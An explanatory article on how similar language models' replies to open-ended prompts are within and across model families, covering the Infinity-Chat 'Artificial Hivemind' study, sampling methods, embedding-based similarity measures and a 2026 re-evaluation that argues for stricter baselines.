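# How similar language models' answers to open-ended prompts are across model families, and whether standard benchmarks can detect lost diversity

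## Open-ended prompts, model families and how response similarity is measured

Large language models are programs that write replies to text from a user. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba each release their own family of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Two models should give the same answer to a factual question, such as the boiling point of water. But a user who asks them for a slogan, a metaphor or advice about a difficult colleague might reasonably expect different replies, and quite often the replies are similar. Researchers have measured this similarity within one model and across developers, but they disagree about what the measurements establish. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mark each answer right or wrong, so a shrinking range of answers might not affect the scores.

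### Where the concern came from

The term "algorithmic monoculture" comes from research on hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used it to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a farming region that plants a single crop and can lose everything to one blight. They found that a group that adopts the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even without a shock like a blight and even when that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each user alone.

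Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that are merely similar, for instance because their developers used the same training data. They were concerned with harm to individuals. If every employer screens résumés with similar software, the same applicant may fail every screen. They measured this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if two employers each reject half of all applicants, and do so independently, a quarter of applicants should be rejected by both. If 40% are, the ratio is 1.6. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

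This applies to generated text only by analogy, since nobody loses a job because two chatbots give similar answers. The worry is that billions of people who write with the help of a few similar systems will receive similar outputs, and that the range of human expression will narrow over time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry to Bommasani and colleagues, though it disputes much of the later evidence.

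### Closed and open-ended prompts

For *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of more than 70 models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts from logs of real conversations into closed and open-ended. The closed prompt "How many atoms are contained in 6.71 grams of sulfur?" has one answer, so when models agree on it, the most likely explanation is that they are right. Correctness can't explain agreement on the open-ended prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", which has endless possible answers.

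Some prompts are hard to classify as open-ended or closed. One prompt asks for an email that thanks Kathy for her fast reply and confirms that her invoice has arrived. Jiang and colleagues count it as closed because the content leaves little to choose, although hundreds of wordings would do. Their annotators also disagreed about individual prompts. Three annotators estimated the number of reasonable answers to the same prompt as fewer than 3, 10 to 20 and more than 20. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) made an earlier version of the distinction, between open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, and "directed" generation, such as translation, where the input largely fixes the output. It also placed some tasks between the two.

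### How a model arrives at a reply

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step until the reply ends. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

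A model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over complete replies, and each reply a user sees is one draw from it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the distribution as a tree with a branch for every possible continuation, and criticizes most research for looking only at the most probable path or a small set of samples. A single reply can't show how much a model's replies vary. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 replies per prompt from each model, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 23 models in 13 languages.

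Two settings change the draw. Temperature, written $t$, rescales the raw scores $u$ from which the model computes its probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1, a model continues "Time is a" with *river* with probability 0.60, *thief* with 0.25, *weaver* with 0.10 and *glacier* with 0.05. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises *river* to 0.83 and reduces *glacier* to under 0.01. Raising it to 2 reduces *river* to 0.43 and increases *glacier* to 0.12. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, so repeating a prompt gives the same reply.

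Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, excludes the least probable tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from the set. With $p$ at 0.9, the example keeps *river*, *thief* and *weaver*, which total 0.95, and *glacier* can no longer occur. Holtzman and colleagues introduced the cutoff because they found that in GPT-2, a model from 2019, tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together had enough probability to turn a text into gibberish.

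Jiang et al. and Davey et al. both sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a low temperature can't explain the similarity they report. Top-p 0.9 excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so the rarest continuations could not appear.

### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents rather than answering requests. Given "Write a metaphor involving time", it may well continue with more classroom exercises. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example conversations with good replies. In preference optimization, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and training makes the favoured kind more probable. In reinforcement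 learning, the model generates replies, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score can come from a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. All of these stages make some replies more probable and others less so, which could explain why assistants sound alike. Overlap in the original training text could also explain it. Jiang and colleagues tested assistants and left models without instruction training to future work, so their figures can't be used to separate the two explanations.

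### From texts to a similarity score

To compare thousands of replies automatically, researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. A separate neural network does the conversion, and its developers train it so that texts with related meanings land near each other. The usual score for two embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

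$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real texts rarely reach 0. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.11 between replies to entirely different prompts. The same cosine can also mean different degrees of similarity in studies that use different embedding models. Davey and colleagues scored one set of human-written answers at 0.657 on average with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which most of this research uses, and at 0.727 with BGE-M3.

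As a check that doesn't use embeddings, Davey and colleagues also divided the number of four-character strings that two texts share by the number that occur in either. They used characters instead of words because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. The measure detects shared wording, so it would miss the similarity between two replies that make the same point in different words.

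### Within-model and cross-model averages

Within-model similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of replies that one model gave to the same prompt. For $n$ replies with embeddings $\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_n$ that is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)$$

For each prompt, cross-model similarity is the average cosine similarity between each reply from one model and each reply from another. The published figures for both within-model and cross-model similarity average these per-prompt scores across prompts. With 50 replies per model, each prompt gives 1,225 pairs within a model and 2,500 pairs between two models.

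Suppose model A answers the time prompt three times and compares time to a river each time, while model B compares it to a river, a thief and a weaver in its three answers. Suppose also that two replies with the same idea have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and two with different ideas have a cosine similarity of 0.7.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Cosines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 3 | 0.9 three times | 0.90 |
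| B with B | 3 | 0.7 three times | 0.70 |
| A with B | 9 | 0.9 three times, 0.7 six times | 0.77 |

Cross-model similarity can be low even when two models have the same distribution over replies, if those replies vary widely. Six of the nine pairs behind that 0.77 compare different ideas. Given enough samples, two models with identical distributions would have the same cross-model similarity as within-model similarity, whatever that value was. The difference between models is therefore better measured by how far the within-model average exceeds the cross-model one. In the toy case the gap is 0.03 (0.80 for A and B together, against 0.77). Across their 23 models, Davey and colleagues report 0.857 within and 0.750 across, a gap of about 0.11, so switching models adds some variety that asking the same model again does not.

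Any average of this kind also combines several components of diversity into one number. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*: variety (how many groups of texts there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread across the groups) and disparity (how far apart the groups are). They tested 21 embedding-based measures by changing one component of the data at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21 and the counterpart of the averages above, did worse than several alternatives on all three components.

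### Same-family pairs in cross-model figures

Many published cross-model averages include pairs of models from the same family. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models, but their main results include three Llama models and several Qwen models, so this range covers pairs both within and across families. In their full results, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 0.88 against itself, 0.82 against the August 2024 version and 0.75 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it also scores 0.81 against DeepSeek-V3, which comes from a different company in a different country. Being in the same family raises similarity in some of these pairs, but other factors clearly raise it too.

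Davey and colleagues also pool same-family and cross-family model pairs, 253 in all, but they report similarity separately for each of the ten pairings between their five families. The lowest similarity among the ten is 0.717.

"Family" is a loose category because it follows the developer's label. For example, Tülu 3 is an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the largest version of Tülu 3 has a similarity score of 0.76 with Meta's own assistant of the same size and 0.80 with a version of GPT-4o, with which it shares no disclosed base model. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that lineage is a poor guide to which models will give similar answers.

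### The effective number of answers

A different approach skips the geometry and counts. Someone, or a judge model, sorts the replies into groups that make the same point, and the shares $p_i$ of those groups give the Shannon entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

which is 0 when every reply falls in one group and grows as replies spread more evenly over more groups. Entropy is awkward to read, so researchers often report its exponential, $e^{H}$, the effective number of answers. A value of 3 means as much spread as three equally common answers would have.

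In the toy case, Model A has an effective number of 1 and Model B has 3. Across their six pooled replies, *river* has a share of 2/3, and *thief* and *weaver* have 1/6 each. The entropy is 0.87, which gives an effective number of about 2.4. This is below 3 because *river* is much more common than the other two ideas.

Measured diversity depends on which replies are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 model-written metaphors about time by what each compared time to and got an effective number of comparisons of 6.23. Some replies, however, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

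### Varied replies, different models, and the views people hold

People use "diversity" for at least three properties of language models, and a model or a market can have one without the others.

The variety of a single model's replies, which the within-model average and the effective number describe, is separate from the difference between models. If one model always compared time to a river and another always compared it to a thief, neither would have any variety, but a user who consulted both would get two ideas. If two models each drew evenly on the same ten metaphors, both would be varied, but a user would gain nothing by switching between them.

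The remaining property is coverage of the views that people actually hold, one of several things that researchers call pluralism. Measuring it requires evidence about people, so comparing models with each other is not enough. A model asked fifty times whether a city should ban cars from its centre might produce fifty essays with different openings, examples and tones, all in favour. Their four-character overlap would be low. Rios-Sialer points out that texts can have a broad vocabulary and convey essentially the same meaning, and argues that diversity is meaningful only once someone has specified which differences matter. For the car ban, the difference that matters is whether any of the essays include the reasons of residents who oppose it.

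## The Infinity-Chat study of more than 70 models

In a study released in October 2025, Jiang and colleagues introduced the term "Artificial Hivemind" for two findings about open-ended prompts. A single model tends to repeat itself, and different models tend to give similar answers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where several of the researchers work.

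### Where the prompts came from

Earlier tests of repetition mostly used narrow tasks, such as asking a model for a random number or a name. Jiang and colleagues wanted prompts from real users, so they started from WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. They kept the 37,426 single-turn English messages that were sent to a GPT-4 model, labeled non-toxic in WildChat, and 15 to 200 characters long.

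GPT-4o then labeled each message by whether the user wanted something meaningful, whether the message was only a greeting or a question about the chatbot, and whether it had one best answer or several equally good ones. It also rewrote unclear messages with minimal changes. It classed 8,817 messages as closed and 26,070 as open-ended, and the open-ended messages make up the Infinity-Chat dataset. The study also includes 31,250 human ratings of model replies, which are relevant mainly to judge models and reward models.

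The 200-character limit excludes prompts in which people describe their situation at length before asking for help, so the results are about short requests with little context.

The researchers labelled about 100 prompts by hand to find out what kinds of open-ended requests people make, then grouped the labels into 6 categories and 17 subcategories. GPT-4o used these to label the whole dataset. A prompt can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

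| Category | Subcategories and their share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative content generation | 58.0% (no further division) | A joke about electric vehicles |
| Brainstorming and ideation | 15.2% (no further division) | A smartwatch feature for senior citizens |
| Open-ended questions | Analytical 22.6%, hypothetical 22.2%, abstract 10.0%, philosophical 3.5%, ambiguous everyday 2.6% | How society might change if telepathy were possible |
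| Alternative perspectives | Controversial 2.5%, value-laden 2.3% | Arguments for allowing the death penalty |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres 38.5%, communication styles 3.2% | Five tweets in the style of a known account |
| Information-seeking | Concept explanation 23.6%, skill development 23.5%, problem solving 19.3%, recommendations 11.0%, personal advice 4.1%, decision support 2.2% | A three-day plan for Osaka |

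Human annotators agreed with 74.7% of GPT-4o's labels, so the shares are approximate. Even so, creative writing clearly dominates, and the two kinds of prompt about contested views together make up less than 5% of the dataset. Studies that use this dataset will therefore provide much more evidence about slogans and stories than about politics or personal dilemmas.

### The 100 test prompts

Running every model on all 26,070 prompts would have been expensive, so the researchers used 100 of them. They recruited 86 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and had three of them rate each prompt. At least two of the three raters considered the prompt open-ended in 89 cases, and one did in the other 11.

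The annotators also estimated how many reasonable answers each prompt had. They chose "more than 20" in 35% of their ratings and "fewer than 3" in 19%. Some prompts leave little room for different answers. One asks for a short summary about the Nissan R390, a 1990s racing car, and accurate summaries should be similar because they draw on the same facts.

Models' replies were only slightly more varied on prompts where annotators saw more room for different answers. Jiang and colleagues measured the average similarity of replies from 42 models, and found it was 0.800 for prompts where at least one annotator had chosen "more than 20" and 0.837 for the rest. They conclude that models don't necessarily give more varied replies when a prompt allows them.

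### The design, and what a given score looks like

Each model generated 50 replies per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. The researchers embedded the replies with text-embedding-3-small. The main paper covers 25 models, chosen as the largest or strongest in their families, which produced 125,000 replies in total. The appendix covers the rest. The newest models came out in the first half of 2025.

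The appendix prints pairs of replies with their scores, which helps with reading the averages:

- Two short essays on global warming that differ by only a few words score 0.996.
- Two metaphors that both compare time to a river score 0.792, although one is a single sentence and the other a long paragraph with boats in it.
- Another pair of river metaphors scores only 0.689. One of the two is about a river without bridges.
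- A river paired with a tapestry scores 0.592 in one case and 0.663 in another.

Two summaries of the Nissan score 0.803 even though they contradict each other. One describes a touring car with a V6 engine, and the other describes a Le Mans car with a V8. So a score around 0.8 can come from a shared idea, or from a shared subject and a similar style.

### Repetition within one model

Jiang and colleagues calculated the average similarity between each model's replies to the same prompt, which gave 2,500 averages for the 25 main models and 100 prompts. Of these, 79% were above 0.8 and 44% were above 0.9. As a baseline, they paired replies at random from the whole pool, regardless of prompt, and all of those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues later disputed that choice of baseline.

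The models differ a good deal. Alibaba's Qwen-Max passed 0.8 on 92 of the 100 prompts, while Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, did so on 56. When the appendix adds the remaining models, the overall share above 0.8 drops from 79% to about 70%. Small models account for much of the drop. In the Qwen2.5 series, whose members differ mainly in size, the pattern is fairly regular:

| Qwen2.5 model, by number of parameters | Prompts with average similarity above 0.8 |
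|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24% |
| 1.5 billion | 42% |
| 3 billion | 55% |
| 7 billion | 66% |
| 14 billion | 69% |
| 32 billion | 80% |
| 72 billion | 74% |

The study did not measure the quality of the replies, so the greater variety in small models' replies does not show that the models are more creative. A very small model's replies may vary more because they go off topic or become incoherent.

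### A sampling method designed for variety

Perhaps the repetition comes from the sampling settings. A higher temperature would add variety, but under top-p it tends to produce incoherent text.

Min-p sampling is an attempt to get around this. It drops every token whose probability is less than a fixed fraction $m$ of the most probable token's:

$$\text{keep token } i \text{ if } p_i \ge m\cdot\max_j p_j$$

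With $m$ at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.06 when the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.60. When many continuations are plausible and the top token has a probability of only 0.10, the cutoff falls to 0.01 and many more tokens can be sampled. Because the cutoff rises with the top token's probability, users can raise the temperature with less risk of gibberish.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test using min-p sampling, with $m$ at 0.1, temperature 2.0 and no top-p cutoff. Very high scores became rarer, but 81% of the similarities still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. The paper describes these figures as shares of response pairs, but the identical set-up suggests they may be shares of per-prompt averages. If so, the comparable figures under top-p are 92% and 79%, and min-p noticeably reduced similarity but still left most prompts with very similar replies.

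The researchers don't regard min-p as a solution. Few systems use it, it works less well on prompts with one right answer, and users have to pick the right sampling method for each request. They would rather developers preserved variety during training.

### Similarity between models

Jiang and colleagues report similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, from two Chinese companies, have the highest score, at 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are close behind at 0.81. The GPT models and the Qwen models that Alibaba offers only as an online service generally score high even when compared with other developers' models.

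The appendix lists a figure for every pair, and averaging those figures for the 25 main models separates same-family pairs from cross-family ones:

| Replies compared | Number of comparisons | Average similarity | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 25 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| From two models in one family | 24 | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| From two models in different families | 276 | 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.82 |

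A handful of cross-family pairs fall slightly below the published range. The lowest is Gemini 1.5 Pro with Command R+, at 0.695.

Same-family pairs therefore do not explain the high similarity between models. They make up 24 of the 300 pairs, and removing them lowers the average similarity by less than 0.01. Belonging to the same family adds about 0.03 to similarity on average, less than the 0.07 gap between comparing a model with itself and comparing it with another model in its family. The similarity must come mostly from something that models from different developers share, or from the prompts themselves.

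Individual models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.75 against Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.76 against both Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-V3. The three Llama models, by contrast, form a recognizable group, scoring 0.81 to 0.82 among themselves and no higher than 0.78 against any other family. The table counts Google's Gemini and Gemma as separate families because their names differ, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash is closer to Gemma 2 (0.77) than to Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.76). Assigning families by developer would move a few pairs from one row to the other but would not change the overall result.

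### Shared phrases and shared ideas

The paper also gives examples of what the replies have in common, which averages don't show. In one, the models had to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs in two or three sentences. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different families, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching", though the prompt required neither phrase.

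Another prompt asks for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models are from Alibaba, so this match, the most striking in the paper, is evidence of similarity only within a model family.

Replies can also share an idea without sharing words. The paper's best-known figure plots all 25 models' replies to the prompt for a metaphor about time, 1,250 in total. An embedding has far too many dimensions to draw, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plotted each reply along the first two. They describe the replies as forming just two clusters, a large one centred on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver. They drew similar plots for other prompts,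 including those for a meaning of life and a story about a colourful toad, and report prominent clusters that contain replies from many models.

### How many models share the most similar answers

Pairwise averages don't show whether replies from different models are so alike that a reader couldn't tell which model wrote which. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 replies to each prompt and counted the models that had written them. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 should come from one model. On average they came from about 8, and for some prompts from more than 10.

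If the 25 models were fully interchangeable, the 50 most similar of the 1,250 replies would behave like a random draw and come from about 22 models, well above the observed eight. The most similar replies do mix several models, and for some prompts a model's reply is closer to another model's reply than to the same model's other replies. But the models remain partly distinguishable, which fits the gap between 0.86 and 0.76.

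### Rewording the prompt

All of these tests sent each model the same text 50 times. Real users word the same request differently, and that alone might restore some variety. Jiang and colleagues took 30 of the test prompts, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each, and used a judge model to check that the meaning stayed the same. Then 42 models answered each of the 150 versions 20 times.

Rewording a prompt lowered the average similarity of replies only slightly, from 0.821 among replies to the original wording to 0.781 between those replies and replies to its paraphrases. The paper prints a small Llama model's replies to five wordings of the request for a time metaphor, and all five compare time to a river. When asked in several ways how the internet shaped society, many models used "profound" or "profoundly" in their first sentence.

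So the repetition doesn't depend on one particular wording. Based on these figures, a user who wants different ideas appears to gain more by switching to a model from another family, which lowers similarity by about 0.10, than by rephrasing the request. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of models and prompts.

### What the researchers conclude, and the open question of causes

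Jiang and colleagues conclude that neither sampling one model repeatedly nor using several models reliably produces diverse answers. They warn that systems that combine several models to get a broader range of ideas may get less variety than their designers expect. They also warn developers who train a new model on text from several older ones to keep it from inheriting the narrow tendencies of any single model. This protection is weaker if the older models give similar answers.

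Their larger concern is that people's writing and thinking will become more uniform, and that dominant cultural expressions will crowd out others. They give "time is a river" as an example of a Western-centric metaphor. The study measured only model replies, so this part of the argument rests on other research. Co-author Yulia Tsvetkov also warns in the Allen School announcement of "shared blind spots and correlated errors" in fields such as medicine and science. This worry is reasonable, but the study didn't count errors, and a high similarity score could reflect either a shared mistake or a shared good answer.

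The researchers acknowledge other limits. The prompts are all in English, and embeddings may miss some of the ways in which creative texts differ.

The paper suggests several causes for the similarity but tests none of them. Besides overlapping training text and post-training, it mentions data that passed through the same suppliers and training on other models' replies, which would carry one model's patterns into another. Models may also generalize similarly from different data. Many of the models' developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check most of these explanations directly. Jiang and colleagues say a full causal analysis is beyond the scope of their study.

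## The 2026 re-evaluation and the choice of baseline

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-evaluation of the Infinity-Chat study. They accepted the similarity scores but disputed what the scores mean. They concluded that the published evidence does not establish an Artificial Hivemind, but left open whether one exists. Jiang and colleagues had given them the replies of 43 open-weight models (models whose parameters the developers publish), which let them redo much of the analysis on the original data. They also collected new replies from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them newer than the models in the original study.

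### Unrelated prompts as a baseline

Whether an average similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar one would expect the replies to be anyway. The original study's only baseline was pairs of replies to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed that baseline and found a median similarity of about 0.11, with roughly one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. Compared with those pairs, a model whose replies average 0.8 looks extraordinarily repetitive.

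But this baseline is very easy to beat. One prompt asks for a blurb for an invented religion, and another asks what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. On-topic replies to the same prompt share a subject, vocabulary and format, whoever writes them, while replies to these two different prompts share none of these. Replies written by people would beat the baseline too, so beating it is no evidence that models converge on the same ideas.

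### Different ideas in answer to the same prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of replies that answer the same prompt but express different ideas. For example, one reply might compare time to a river and the other might compare it to a thief. Both are short English metaphors about time in a chatbot's style, and their similarity provides an estimate of how much similarity comes from the prompt alone.

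To find such pairs, the critics used two methods to decide which replies express different ideas. For all 50 prompts in the data they used, they grouped the replies by embedding with software and compared replies from different groups. For 15 of the prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 replies per prompt and assigned each reply to one core idea, without access to the embeddings.

| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
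|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to different prompts | about 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different embedding groups | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and same model, under min-p sampling, as Jiang and colleagues reported | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

The 0.8 threshold is 0.69 above the old baseline but only 0.08 to 0.10 above the new one. A pair that scores 0.75 could easily be two different answers, such as a river and a thief.

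The embedding groups are the weaker of the two constructions, because the researchers used the same embeddings to decide which replies differ and to measure how much they differ. The grouping can also be too fine. If it puts two river metaphors in separate groups, they count as different ideas and raise the baseline. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the first grouping method gave no usable result, so the researchers used one that always makes five groups. Using three or eight groups instead kept the median between 0.715 and 0.728, so the choice of five hardly matters. The labels avoid the circularity of the embedding groups but cover fewer prompts. The medians from the two constructions are close, which is reassuring.

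The baseline also varies widely from prompt to prompt. With the embedding groups, the typical similarity of different ideas was 0.26 for one prompt and 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 on 11 of the 50 prompts. No single threshold works for all prompts, because a score of 0.8 would be far above the baseline for some and below it for others.

Even within one prompt, cosine similarity is only a rough guide to whether two replies share an idea. In about 73% of comparisons on the typical prompt, two replies labelled with the same idea have a higher cosine than two labelled with different ideas, compared with 50% for guessing.

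### The effect that remains

The stricter baseline does not make the original effect disappear. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 under min-p sampling. Dividing by the two baseline shares gives

$$\frac{61.2}{32}\approx 1.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{61.2}{20}\approx 3.1$$

so pairs from the same model pass the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the old baseline made it look.

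This ratio is uncertain because the original paper's description of the 61.2% is ambiguous. The figure may be a share of per-prompt averages rather than of individual pairs. If so, the matching figure from the embedding groups is the 22% of prompts on which different ideas average above 0.8, and the ratio rises to nearly 3. With the labelled ideas, the ratio would be about 9, but that estimate is unreliable because only one of the 15 labelled prompts passes 0.8.

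However, the 61.2% describes pairs from a single model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so most of them presumably join replies by two different models. Some of the gap could therefore reflect one model's habits of phrasing rather than ideas. The critics found almost no sign of such habits in replies to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of 0.111 within a model and 0.109 across models. It is unknown whether these habits matter more when the topic is the same.

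The new baseline may also be too strict. It consists of replies written by models, so if all models write in a similar register and at a similar length, that shared style raises the baseline. The calculation then subtracts the shared style as though the prompt had caused it, even though that style is part of what worries people about homogeneity.

A more basic limit is that the remaining gap is evidence that models repeat ideas, but it can't show that they do so more than people would. The baseline excludes every pair of replies that shares an idea, and any group of writers will produce some of those pairs. If a hundred people wrote a metaphor about time, several would surely choose a river, so their replies would also be more similar than this baseline.

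### What the models compared time to

The original paper describes the time metaphors as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description by recording what each reply compares time to. They labelled 15 replies by hand as examples, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the rest from the text alone. As a check, a separate run of a language model named the comparisons in 100 new replies and 100 original ones without seeing the existing labels. Its main choice matched one of the recorded comparisons in all 100 new replies and in 96 of the original ones.

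| Time compared to | All 750 new replies | The 617 new replies with one metaphor | The 2,150 original replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

A reply can contain several comparisons, so the columns for all replies add up to more than 100%.

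Comparisons to a weaver are a small minority everywhere, and in the original replies, comparisons to a thief are more common. The description as two clusters is therefore wrong, because the river dominates and the many other comparisons are each rare.

The original plot gave a different impression because it flattens the embeddings to two dimensions. In the 43-model data, those two dimensions capture only about 18% of the variation, and it takes 186 to capture 90%. Clustering in more dimensions usually finds more than two groups, but the number depends heavily on the method. At the critics' main settings, three methods found 42, 5 and 4 groups in the same original replies. Some coarser settings found exactly two. The labels are better evidence, since anyone can check them by reading the metaphors.

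The effective numbers of 6.23 and 7.11 overstate how varied the replies are. In the new data, 132 replies offered several metaphors to choose from. Three Gemini models did this more than 80% of the time, and none of the five OpenAI models did. Of the 37 things that the new replies compared time to, 26 appear only in these multiple-metaphor replies. The original data have a similar problem because one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, answered with long brainstorming lists. Without its 50 replies, the effective number for the original data is 2.05.

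The re-analysis refutes the two clusters, but the answers are still concentrated. If anything, the correction makes the result worse for models, since a user who asks for one metaphor is even less likely to get something other than a river. Based on the counts for the 617 single-metaphor replies, two replies picked at random would make the same comparison about 73% of the time.

One limit of the re-analysis is that its set of 43 models differs from the set of 25 behind the original figure, which included models offered only as a service. Another is that there is no single correct level of detail for the labels. Counting oceans and tides as rivers would lower the effective number, and separating slow rivers from floods would raise it. With either choice, the second most common comparison would still be far less common than the first.

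### Time is an unusually repetitive topic

Using time as the example also made high similarity more likely. The critics asked their 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics and collected 50 replies from each model per topic. Within-model similarity was highest for time, at 0.854, and lowest for food, at 0.741.

Claude Fable 5 also sorted 100 replies per topic by their core idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of replies about time and 72% about change, but only 23% about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.57 for change to 4.90 for nature. Anyone who knows only the river example will overestimate how repetitive models are in general, though even 4.90 is few ideas for 100 replies from 15 models.

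The same data illustrate how measuring diversity by embeddings and by distinct ideas can give opposite results. Across all 15 models, replies about hope are slightly more similar than replies about travel, with average embedding similarities of roughly 0.68 and 0.65. But the replies about hope contain more distinct ideas, with an effective number of 4.42 against 2.95.

### Eight models out of a possible 22

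In the original study, the 50 most similar replies came from about eight models. The study compared this count only with 1, the count that completely distinct models would give. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the count the study's best-designed measurement but point out that it also needs an upper reference point.

If the models were interchangeable, the 50 selected replies would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model wrote 50 of the 1,250 replies and the other models wrote 1,200, so the probability that a given model is missing from the draw is

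$$\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\approx 0.125$$

Each model therefore appears with probability 0.875, and the expected number of models is $25\times 0.875\approx 21.9$. The observed number is eight, about a third of the way from 1 to 21.9, which is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

The critics call 21.9 a heuristic because the most similar replies are not a random draw. The calculation still holds if the models are strictly interchangeable, since the model names attached to the replies would then be random whichever 50 were selected. It is harder to know what count to expect from 25 writers with a healthy variety of ideas, because nobody has measured it.

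The count also mixes similarity between models with repetition within one model. If one model returned the same sentence 50 times, it could fill the whole set by itself, even if the other 24 models wrote near-copies of that sentence. A low count can therefore mean that models differ, or that one of them repeats itself almost word for word.

### Diversity within models, between models and in the pool

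To avoid this kind of confusion, Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a distinction from ecology. Two forests can have the same 50 species even if every plot in the first contains all 50 and each plot in the second contains only one. Counting the species in each whole forest gives the same result, so ecologists also measure the diversity within plots and between plots.

For language models, a plot is one model's set of replies. The critics measured spread with Rao's quadratic entropy, which here is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs, including each reply paired with itself. If every model contributes the same number of replies, the spread adds up exactly:

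$$Q_{\text{pooled}}=Q_{\text{within}}+Q_{\text{between}}$$

$Q_{\text{within}}$ is the average spread of a single model's replies, and $Q_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the models' average embeddings around their common centre. The models form a hivemind in the full sense only if both are low.

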